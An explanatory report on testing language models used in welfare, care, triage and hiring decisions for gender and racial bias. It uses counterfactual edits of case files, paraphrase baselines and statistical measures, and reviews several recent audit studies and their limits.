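A language model can edit a case file without confusing the people in it, but it may also change details the tester didn't ask it to change. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes writing a job applicant's file without any identity first, then adding the identity, to keep it separate from the qualifications. The paper warns that a model told to add an identity may also add stereotypes, and it suggests that people review a sample of the results.

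### Checking the facts and the plausibility

After editing, the tester can compare the two versions word by word and ask someone who knows the law to approve every difference, because even a small edit can matter. In a medical example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg changed the answer to a question about the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In the housing benefit file, the tester can calculate the award by hand for both versions. If either award isn't £95, the pair is invalid.

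A new address needs particular care because the government sets the rent cap separately for each rental market area. The tester should pick two streets in the same council area and the same rental market area. The new address must then replace the old one everywhere it appears, including on the tenancy agreement and the payslips.

Some edits change the meaning of words and figures elsewhere in the file. By the World Health Organization's thresholds, a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant. If a tester changes the patient's sex and leaves the blood test alone, only one version of the file describes an illness. A word-by-word comparison would not reveal this, so a clinician has to read both versions.

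The altered file also has to describe somebody who could exist. A man with a history of pregnancy looks like a clerical error, and a system that sends his claim for checking is working correctly. Young and Matthews removed 4,577 stays for pregnancy and childbirth before they drew their sample, and later left 22 more cases unpaired for conditions such as prostate complaints. Contradictions can be subtler, and a test of Rotterdam's welfare fraud model also included people who could not exist among real claimants. One fairly cheap check is to mix altered files with genuine ones and ask experienced caseworkers to pick out the altered ones.

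### The London care records

The most detailed example using public-sector files is Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman asked whether language models summarise a person's care needs differently when the person's gender changes. Social workers at one London council recorded the material between 2010 and 2020. Each assessment included a "pen portrait" describing the person's needs.

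Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people and removed the following:

- Short texts. Dropping portraits of fewer than 200 words left 2,030. Texts that short presumably have little need of a summary.
- Duplicates and near-duplicates, which would have counted the same material more than once.
- Texts that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would not describe a comparable situation.
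- Texts that mentioned sex-specific body parts, such as a history of mastectomy.
- Texts of more than 500 words, which exhausted the memory of the computer's graphics card. Confidentiality rules prevented the use of more powerful machines in the cloud, and shorter texts were also easier to match.
- Pairs that failed a matching check after the swap.

This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The steps after the first removed 1,413 texts in total, but the paper doesn't report how many each step removed.

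Rickman used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to make the swaps. The model first copied out each text, correcting the spelling and punctuation, and then produced the other gender's version from the clean copy. Without the first step, only one version might have contained the social worker's typing errors. For the matching check, software split both versions into sentences and compared the word counts, ignoring gendered words and very common ones. Lists of very common words usually include "not", so a check like this could miss a swap that dropped a negation. It would be safer to keep such words in the comparison when reusing the method.

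### Four models and a regression

Rickman then had four models summarise both versions of each text. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, were current when the work began. Meta's BART and Google's T5 dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Each model summarised each version at six settings for maximum length, producing 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.

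To compare the tone of the summaries, Rickman scored them with two existing programs. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative. Regard gives a score between 0 and 1 and was designed to detect prejudice against social groups. Rickman then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified notation is

$$s_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_m + \beta_g + \beta_{mg} + \beta_\ell + u_{im} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

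Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of summary $j$ of text $i$. The terms $\beta_m$, $\beta_g$ and $\beta_\ell$ account for the model, the gender and the length limit. Some texts describe grimmer circumstances than others, so $u_{im}$ gives each text its own typical score under each model, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The important term is $\beta_{mg}$, which measures how far a model's gender gap differs from that of the baseline model, BART. On SiEBERT, BART's summaries of men score 0.009 lower than its summaries of women. Gemma's $\beta_{mg}$ widens this gap by 0.033, to about 0.042.

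| Model | Regard, women minus men | SiEBERT, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.0094* |
| T5 | −0.0049* | −0.0100* |
| Gemma | 0.0069* | 0.0420* |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |

A positive figure means the summaries of women were more positive, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Gemma's gap on SiEBERT is roughly four more positive sentences in every hundred for women. That is small on average, but only Gemma's summaries were significantly more positive for women on both measures. T5's were significantly more positive for men on both, by smaller amounts. In a working-paper version with appendices, Rickman repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled sets of the data. Gemma's gap was significant in all 1,000 on SiEBERT and in 962 on Regard. Llama 3's was significant in 40 and 32 respectively, about what chance would produce. The results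 for BART and T5 were less stable and disappeared under some other statistical models.

A more positive tone can disadvantage women in a care assessment, because a person's problems are the reason for providing care.

### What Gemma left out

Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5% more terms for physical health than its summaries of women (15,065 against 14,391) and about 8% more terms for mental health (3,623 against 3,351). Llama 3's counts were almost equal. The significance tests on these totals probably overstate the certainty, because they treat six summaries of the same text as independent. For individual words, Rickman added a second test that compares summaries of the same text, and several differences were significant in both tests. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

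In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old Mr Smith as living alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about Mrs Smith, it wrote that "despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care".

A model could produce such differences by inventing illnesses for men or by leaving recorded ones out of women's summaries. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the source text. The gap in Gemma's output therefore came mainly from omission.

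English councils allocate care according to need. Under the 2015 eligibility regulations, a person qualifies only if, among other things, a physical or mental impairment or illness leaves them "unable to achieve two or more" of a list of everyday outcomes, such as maintaining personal hygiene. "Unable" is therefore close to being a legal term, and a manager who reads that Mrs Smith can maintain her personal care may conclude that she achieves one of the outcomes unaided. Rickman expects summaries to matter most when the reader doesn't know the person, such as a manager deciding how quickly to send someone out. Meeting the person should correct some false impressions, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect it to correct them all.

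The study measured only summaries. No one used them to decide how many hours of help to award, so the study can't show how much care a woman would lose. According to LSE's press release, it is unclear which models councils use.

Another reason to test summaries separately from decisions is that bias in a summary may be harder to notice than an error in a transcript, though its effects could be more serious, as Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* observes. Nghiem and colleagues told their models to avoid gendered pronouns and sensitive attributes, and 99.6% of the summaries omitted the applicant's first name. When the researchers changed the name, the factual sentences stayed largely stable, but the sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job varied somewhat more. The applicant's name can therefore influence a summary even when the summary doesn't mention it.

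When Nghiem and colleagues had another language model make hiring judgments from these summaries, the name made the judgments less stable but did not consistently favour any group. Rickman found no significant average difference between men and women for Llama 3, which is good news, but the average could likewise hide pairs in which the woman came off worse, balanced by others in which the man did.

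### What the study could not test

The 617 usable pairs represent a fifth of the people in the original data. The missing files include some of the hardest, such as those of people who have suffered domestic violence or an illness specific to their sex. Rickman sees no compelling reason why longer texts would change how models write about gender. That may be right for word choice, but a summary of a long file has to leave out more than a summary of a short one. This gives a model more opportunities to omit a woman's illness, and busy staff are less likely to check the summary against the original.

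If details in a file can't be swapped without changing the legal facts, a tester can still check the file's summary against a list of the legally relevant facts. In a domestic violence case, this check would find a missing injury or threat, but it would not show what the model would have written about a person of the other sex.

The measuring tools needed testing too. Rickman had planned to use a third program for scoring tone, based on a model called DistilBERT. Before summarising anything, Rickman ran all three programs on the source texts, where the male and female versions described identical needs. SiEBERT and Regard showed no significant difference. The DistilBERT program very consistently scored the male versions lower, by about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Rickman dropped it. Rickman later found a gap of about 0.007 in the Regard scores for Gemma's summaries. The two scales aren't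 strictly comparable, but a biased measure could have produced an apparent effect of that size even if the summaries had been fair.

Llama 3's part in preparing the files is a harder problem, because it cleaned every text, made every swap, and was then one of the four models tested. It performed best of the four, possibly because it handles both versions of a text more evenly when it has written them itself. The swapped versions had also passed through Llama 3 once more than the originals, and most of them were about men because most of the originals were about women. The matching check limits how much Llama 3's involvement could have affected the results, and that involvement doesn't explain why Gemma's summaries differed so much more than those of BART and T5, which worked from the same files. But to be confident that Llama 3 itself treats both versions evenly, someone would need to repeat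 the test on swaps made by hand or by a different model.

### Later tests on similar records

The newer of these models date from 2024, and a council buying a system now would probably get a different one. Young and Matthews tested five more recent models, including Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 9,346 pairs built from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. The models assigned different urgency levels to the male and female versions in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these differences may be ordinary instability, since *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that rewording a case changes answers about as often as changing the patient's gender does. But two of the five models showed a clear bias against women, so the problem persists in newer models.

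*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) used records closer to Rickman's. A nonprofit had kept notes on 471 homeless people, and Llama models predicted what kind of housing each person would reach. The study compared how often the predictions were right for different groups, without swapping any details in the records. For a model trained further on past outcomes, a group's rate of correct predictions differed from the overall rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Adding summaries of the notes reduced this gap to 2.1 points.

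This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers kept about 15% of the clients for testing, or some 70 people, and the data contained about four men for every woman. Comparing groups also leaves open whether their circumstances differed, an uncertainty that altered pairs remove. However, group comparison works on files whose details nobody could plausibly swap.

Public bodies' own evaluations have often focused on other things. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils about AI transcription tools and found that assessments of these tools put efficiency ahead of the effects on people (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that it is not known how errors in the Home Office's pilot of asylum summaries were distributed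 by nationality or language.

Swapping nationalities could not easily provide that information. Whether an asylum seeker faces persecution depends on conditions in their country, so changing the nationality in an interview transcript changes the claim. The places, officials and events in the applicant's account would also no longer make sense. The Home Office could instead have experts check equal numbers of summaries for each nationality and record which relevant facts were missing.

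## How do you tell reliance on an attribute from general instability?

A changed decision may have little to do with the excluded attribute even when the tester has edited the file perfectly, because some language models change some of their answers after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace measured this on 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, chosen so that the patient's gender had no bearing on the answer. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence.

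Together, the two figures mostly show that the model's diagnoses change easily. The first figure alone would look like strong evidence that the model diagnoses men and women differently, but if gender mattered no more than wording, a gap this large between the figures would still occur by chance about 27% of the time. For a larger model, the figures were 7.4% for changing gender and 6.0% for paraphrasing. Chance would produce that gap only about 4% of the time, so this model may have reacted slightly to gender itself, though paraphrasing produced nearly as many changes.

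### Why an edit changes more than the attribute

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tester who changes "Mr" to "Ms" means to change the applicant's stated sex, but also gives the model a different token, which may be rarer or may usually appear in other kinds of text. If the answer changes, the cause could be the applicant's stated sex, the new token, or both.

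Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from medical statistics for an intervention that combines several things. A file can indicate gender with a title, a pronoun, a first name or the word "female". If these versions produce different results, as they did for Young and Matthews, there is no single "effect of gender" to measure.

Statisticians have several remedies. A tester can define the edit so narrowly that only one version of it exists, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third, comparing the edit with a harmless one as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

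### The paraphrase baseline

Their method has four steps:

1. Make the altered pair and work out what share of the file's tokens the edit changed.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original file, changing the same share of tokens but not the meaning. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and allowed up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target. If every attempt missed, they normally kept the closest one that changed fewer tokens.
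3. Run the original, the altered file and the paraphrase through the same system.
4. For each file, subtract the change that the paraphrase caused from the change that the altered attribute caused, and test whether the average of these differences is above zero.

The last step is a paired test, which compares two edits of the same file. Some files are so borderline that any edit might change the decision, and pairing keeps them from distorting the comparison.

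Matching the share of tokens matters because bigger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. It changed 14% when they paraphrased 60% of the tokens. Comparing a small name swap with a thorough rewrite would therefore make the name look harmless.

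In Helen Marsh's housing benefit file, the paraphrase might say that her employer has "reduced" her hours instead of "cut" them. Somebody who knows the law should approve these changes too. One of the study's paraphrases turned a patient's "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one, which a doctor might reasonably take to be worse. Such slips raise the baseline and make it harder to detect reliance on the attribute.

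Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, adding one fixed sentence to every file, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." A fixed sentence can't match edits of different lengths, and it has to be irrelevant to the decision in question. This one would be relevant in a care assessment, since it suggests that the person has someone to help them.

A more targeted placebo puts a neutral word where the attribute would go. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compared "White" and "Black" with "standing" in the same position. On average across five models, "White" raised a standard accuracy score by 0.025 and "Black" raised it by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The words' racial meaning therefore seems to have mattered, although a single neutral word is a limited control. For names, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) uses invented groups whose names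 all signal the same race and sex. Any difference between those groups is a false alarm, so the comparison shows how often the test design produces one.

### Running the same file twice

The easiest comparison is to run the unchanged file again. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.41% of its judgments after a demographic edit and 1.33% on a repeat run, and concludes that the model was responding systematically to the edit. That is probably right, but a repeat run doesn't show whether a paraphrase would have changed as many judgments.

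Yang and colleagues compared the two controls on medical cases. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeat runs did, but only 2 of those 14 clearly produced more change than paraphrasing did. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

Repeat runs are still worth doing because they show how much decisions vary when the text stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each through one model. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a question for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An agency should therefore measure its own system, separately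 for each kind of decision.

Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave the same decisions every time. A model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent decisions in 2.3% of comparisons. If the deployed system uses a higher temperature, though, a test at zero examines a different system from the one in use.

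### Three ways to measure the change

The flip rate difference is the flip rate for the attribute minus the flip rate for the paraphrase. For the small DeepSeek model, it is 14.9 − 14.1 = 0.8 percentage points. To test it, Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples with replacement from their cases and counted how often the difference vanished. This measure is easy to explain to an agency, but it misses every change too small to alter the decision and doesn't show who benefited from the flips.

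Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the model's probabilities moved, whether or not the decision changed. If $P$ is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers before the edit, $Q$ is the set after it, and $M$ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when nothing has moved and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. If the probability of an award falls from 95% to 85%, the decision stays the same but the divergence is about 0.02. It would also be 0.02 if the probability rose from 85% to 95%, so this measure ignores direction as well. Testers also need the model's probabilities, which some commercial developers do not reveal.

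The signed regression coefficient does record direction. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. In simplified notation,

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the baseline edit, $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made them male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. A negative $\beta$ means that the answer became less likely for women. Because swaps in both directions go into the same calculation, an effect that comes merely from editing the text largely cancels out. Unfortunately, so do real effects that run in opposite directions. If a system favours women in half the files and men in the other half, $\beta$ can be zero.

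### MedPerturb with a baseline

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 36 medical students. The part on gender and style used 100 short case descriptions, each edited in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound hesitant, and making the language more colourful. The models and students then said whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed tests or other resources. The study concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than the students, but it had no paraphrase baseline.

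Its measure was mutual information, which is high when the answer about the original case reliably predicts the answer about the edited one. This can mislead when a model nearly always gives the same answer. In Yang and colleagues' rerun, a small Llama model recommended tests or other resources in 99 of 100 cases. Even if it never changed an answer, its mutual information could not exceed about 0.06. A student who said yes half the time and changed one answer in five would score about 0.19, though far less consistent. Some of the reported difference between models and students may therefore come from the measure.

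Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama models with matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. With that many tests, some would look significant by chance, so they lowered the usual 5% threshold to about 0.4%. Only 5 tests met it, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Colourful language changed that model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. This result is a little uncertain, because some of the colourful rewrites were so long that no paraphrase could match them.

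No gender edit produced a significant result when compared with either the paraphrase or the fixed sentence. This evidence partly supports the original study's finding about style but does not support its finding about gender.

### Testing the test

A method that dismisses so many apparent effects might be too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller Llama model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, far more than after a paraphrase, and all five measures detected the effect. As a negative control, they added one year to the patient's age and asked the same question. No measure found a significant effect for the larger model. For the smaller one, one measure gave a p-value just under the 5% threshold, which is not surprising with ten tests.

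The positive control is rather easy to pass. No realistic bias would change 87% of decisions, so passing is only weak evidence that the method can detect a modest bias.

Yang and colleagues ran a better check with short professional biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two Qwen models to identify each person's job, and swapped the gender in 4,472 of the biographies. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But in a regression, describing the person as a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a shift too consistent to be plausibly explained by chance.

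The decisions rarely flipped because the models put the probability of "professor" close to 0% or 100% for most biographies. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units from one biography to another, so a shift of half a unit was usually too small to change the answer. But if a model had started at even odds, the same shift would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. In a benefits system, such a bias would mainly change decisions on borderline claims, so a test on clear-cut files would hardly detect it.

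### Counting which way the flips go

Suppose a tester replaces a name like Marsh with a name like Yusuf in each of 1,000 housing benefit files, and two systems each change 149 of their decisions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Award as Marsh, refusal as Yusuf | 75 | 120 |
| Refusal as Marsh, award as Yusuf | 74 | 29 |
| Total flips | 149 | 149 |
| Additional refusals as Yusuf | 1 | 91 |

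Both systems have a flip rate of 14.9%. If paraphrasing flips 141 decisions in each, they also have the same flip rate difference, 0.8 points. A tester who looked only at these figures would clear both systems, even though System B refuses 91 more claims with the second kind of name than with the first.

The standard test for this is McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. If the name made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. System A's split of 75 to 74 is as even as 149 flips can be, so System A is unstable but shows no sign of a directed bias. System B is also unstable, but its flips split 120 to 29. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a trillion tests, so System B has a directed bias as well.

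Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2 changed their urgency ratings at similar rates, in 12.0% and 12.7% of emergency cases, when the patient's gender changed. Mistral's changes disadvantaged men and women about equally, but about two-thirds of DeepSeek's gave the woman the less urgent rating. Among patients with chest pain, 91 of DeepSeek's changes gave the woman the less urgent rating and 10 gave it to the man.

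They then removed the name, age and gender from both versions, which should have left the two texts identical. DeepSeek still gave different ratings in 11.9% of pairs, but the changes now went in both directions equally often. Nearly all its flips could have come from instability, so the flip rate alone would not have revealed the bias.

When a test compares more than two groups, chance alone widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If scores vary only at random, the gap across six groups is on average 2.25 times the gap between two. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same applications under names signalling six combinations of race and gender in *AgentFairBench*. In an earlier draft, they compared the six-way gap with the gap between two repeat runs and mistook the ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias.

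### DiscrimEval and the decisions of 2023

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested decisions much closer to those of a public body. The researchers, all at the AI company Anthropic, had a language model suggest decisions that someone might one day hand to such a model, and kept the 70 suitable ones, a set now known as DiscrimEval. Each of the 70 describes a person and asks a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is the better answer for that person. Seventeen concern government or law, including welfare benefits, public housing, tourist visas and parole.

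Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 135 versions of each scenario, or 9,450 in all. The researchers compared Claude 2.0's log-odds of "yes" for each group with those for a white man of 60. A difference of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and to disfavour people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when only a name suggested the person's race.

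They also rewrote the scenarios in other styles, such as a formal list, an emotional plea and a sloppy note with typing errors. The size of the effects varied, but their direction mostly stayed the same. One remedy for a compound treatment is to try many versions of the text like this and see whether the effect is stable.

Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval with a paraphrase baseline on two Llama models. They compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 other descriptions, of which two differed in gender, four in race and eight in age. Some raw effects were large. Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. But none of the 14 comparisons showed significantly more change than a paraphrase of the same size.

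This does not refute the 2023 result. Yang and colleagues point out that they tested different models, and Llama's behaviour can't establish how Claude 2.0 behaved. The tests they used here also ignored direction. Suppose a model starts at even odds in all 70 scenarios, and describing the person as Black raises the log-odds by 1 every time. Paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in every case, so an unsigned test finds no difference between the two changes, even though the model consistently favours one group.

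An average shift of 1.00 could reflect a pattern like this one, and a signed comparison with the paraphrases would help settle whether it does. The re-analysis shows only that these Llama models respond to rewording about as strongly as to a change in a person's race, which doesn't establish that they have no racial bias.

### Why a null result is weak evidence of no effect

The MedPerturb tests used only 100 cases. With the larger DeepSeek model, the gender swap caused 1.4 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing, and detecting this difference took 919 questions. In 100 cases, the same difference would be one or two answers. Lowering the threshold for significance, as Yang and colleagues rightly did, also makes a small real effect easier to miss.

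Flip rates have a further weakness when a system answers partly at random. Let $p$ be the chance of an award under one name and $q$ the chance under the other. If the tester runs each version once, the chance that the decisions differ is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

Part of the expected flip rate comes from how often each version of the file gets a different decision on a repeat run. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that changing the name adds only the square of its effect on the chance of an award. If the change lowers that chance by 10 percentage points, it adds 1 percentage point to the expected flip rate.

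Suppose a file has a 60% chance of a given outcome under the name Marsh and a 50% chance under the name Yusuf. The two versions will disagree half the time, but so will two runs of the Yusuf file. A tester who compares only these disagreement rates will miss the 10-point difference, which can be found by comparing the average outcomes over many runs.

Large samples can reveal much smaller effects. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) used records from two countries and found that a model rated female patients an average of 0.011 points less urgent. The effect was consistent, but nobody has established that it matters clinically. A tester therefore needs to decide in advance how large an effect would matter.

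A tester who finds no effect should at least report the smallest effect the test could have detected, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* does. It also helps to plant a known bias and check that the test finds it, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* requires. For the housing benefit system, the tester could lower every tenth score under the second name by a fixed amount. If the test misses this planted bias, finding no bias in the real system is very weak evidence that none exists.

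### What the baseline answers in law

If an agency's system changes some decisions when only the claimants' names are changed, the agency may reply that rewording a sentence changes just as many. That reply is relevant to a complaint of discrimination, provided that the name changes also don't consistently favor one group. It suggests that the claimants' apparent origin was not why the decisions changed.

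If the complaint is that the system relies on irrelevant considerations, the reply makes the agency's position worse. A rate of 14.1% means that about one decision in seven changes when somebody rewords a sentence. The housing benefit rules do not let an award depend on whether the tenant wrote "cut" or "reduced". *Position* (2026) treats sensitivity to paraphrasing and demographic bias as two failures to meet the same requirement, that a model's output should stay the same when the meaning of the request does. On this view, the paraphrase baseline is itself an invariance test that the system has failed.

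The baseline is also an average over many files, while a claimant has only one. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same text, and it refuses Amina Yusuf's claim but grants it when only the name changes. Under the "but for" test in *Bostock*, the name need not be the only cause, so it is hardly a defence that a paraphrase would also have flipped the decision. She would still have to show, by trying other names of each kind, that the system was not reacting to an unfamiliar word. If the system answers partly at random, a single flip proves little, so the tester should run both versions many times.

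The agency might also object that human officials are inconsistent. Gourabathina and colleagues found that medical students generally agreed with one another less than the models did, although the difference was not statistically significant for the gender and style edits. The objection has some force where the law leaves room for judgment, since two reasonable officials may lawfully reach different results, but much less where the regulations fix the award at £95.

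The remedy also depends on whether the problem is instability or directed bias. An agency can reduce instability by running each file several times and taking the majority decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with five runs and eliminated 39% of the disagreement. But this can make a directed bias worse. If a claim has a 60% chance of success under the name Marsh and a 40% chance under the name Yusuf, taking the majority of five independent runs changes those chances to 68% and 32%. The decisions become more consistent, but the gap between the two names grows from 20 percentage points to about 37.

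## Do wording, the standing of a source and document order change decisions?

A housing benefit award should not depend on how elegantly the tenant writes, how famous their employer is, or which document a clerk scanned first, just as it should not depend on the tenant's name, sex or race. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared details of this kind with names, using a method called ICE-Guard.

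### The ICE-Guard study

Basu and Chakraborty built 3,000 vignettes, which are short invented case descriptions, covering ten kinds of decision. Each vignette had a second version that differed in one of three ways:

- Identity: "James Smith" became "Jamal Washington".
- Source prestige: a study from Harvard Medical School became one from a community college.
- Framing: a 95% survival rate became a 5% death rate.

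Eleven language models then chose between fixed options, such as a diversion programme, probation or prison. On average, the decision changed in 2.2% of pairs after an identity swap, 5.8% after a prestige swap and 5.0% after a framing swap. These rates differed widely between kinds of decision.

| Decision | Identity | Source prestige | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment advice | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
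| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Insurance claims | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Sentencing | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| University admission | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Overall, GLM-5 changed 1.1% of its decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 changed 1.3%, while Qwen3-32B changed 7.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 4% of its decisions after identity swaps and 10% after prestige swaps. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that developers have largely dealt with sensitivity to identity but neglected sensitivity to prestige and framing.

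The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. Basu and Chakraborty also ran 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of those decisions changed. The average for prestige is barely above that noise level, and the average for framing equals it. Both averages depend heavily on investment advice, and without it prestige falls to 3.9% and framing to 3.3%.

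The noise level is also hard to interpret. Swapping a name apparently changed fewer decisions than swapping a comma, which isn't very plausible. The control pairs may have described more borderline cases, and if so, 5% is a poor baseline for the other pairs.

Each model received only ten vignettes for each combination of decision and swap, so a single flip changed its flip rate by 10 percentage points. Pooling the models gives about 110 pairs per combination. Only three of the 30 combinations have a 95% confidence interval entirely above the noise level: prestige and framing in investment advice, and prestige in hiring.

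Basu and Chakraborty also compared the reasons that the models gave for the two versions. They found that the reasons differed in substance in 80% of the 140 flips and took this as a sign that the flips were not just noise. But a model that changes its answer at random will usually write new reasons to match, so this check can't distinguish random flips from those caused by the difference between the versions.

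None of the ten decisions concerns benefits or immigration. The closest evidence comes from 300 sentencing vignettes that Basu and Chakraborty based on real American defendants. GPT-5.2 changed its recommendation in 7.5% of pairs that differed in the defendant's identity, 14% of pairs that differed in who had assessed the defendant's risk, and 16% of pairs in which one version stressed reoffending and the other rehabilitation. These rates are well above those for the invented sentencing cases, but they come from one model, while the earlier rates are averages across eleven. The 14% and 16% figures also represent only seven and eight changed recommendations out of 50.

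### When a source's standing is relevant

In one investment vignette, the recommendation to buy a company's shares comes either from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst or from a retail investor's blog. The company's accounts are the same in both versions. Basu and Chakraborty count a changed decision as bias, but an investor could sensibly give the analyst's view more weight. The 22.6% therefore probably includes some ordinary weighing of evidence.

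Public officials weigh sources too. A heart specialist's report may lawfully outweigh a neighbour's letter about whether a claimant can climb stairs. How much a source's standing matters can depend on when the claim was filed. For American disability claims filed before 27 March 2017, officials had to give controlling weight to the opinion of the claimant's own doctor if it was well supported and consistent with the other evidence. For later claims, they look mainly at how well supported and consistent the opinion is, although they may still consider the doctor's specialty and relationship with the patient.

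A fairer test would change only the prestige of the institution and keep the author's qualifications and knowledge of the claimant the same. The tester could replace a cardiologist at a famous teaching hospital with an equally qualified one at a small district hospital. In Helen Marsh's file, the letter about her reduced hours could come from a supermarket chain or a corner shop. Either employer knows how many hours she works, so the award should stay at £95 unless the agency has a real reason to doubt that the letter is genuine.

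A label can change how a model judges a text even when the text stays the same. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports an experiment in which models compared pairs of answers labelled as the work of a human, a language model or an unknown author, and preferred those labelled human. In one set of comparisons, swapping the human and language-model labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 22%. This matters for agencies because many applicants now use chatbots to write their letters, and who wrote a letter usually has little bearing on whether the rent and wages it states are correct.

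### Extracting the facts and applying a fixed rubric

Basu and Chakraborty's remedy is to have the language model read the case and fill in a short form, and to have an ordinary program make the decision by applying a fixed rubric to the form. In their lending example, good credit earns 2 points, stable employment 1 and low debt 1, and the program approves any applicant with at least 2 points. The program does not receive the applicant's name or the wording of the application.

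| Model | Flips when the model decides | Flips with extraction and rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

Three other models improved by 28% to 49%. Basu and Chakraborty attribute GPT-5.2's worse result to inconsistent extraction. Part of the increase may be due to chance, since the two runs used different numbers of vignettes.

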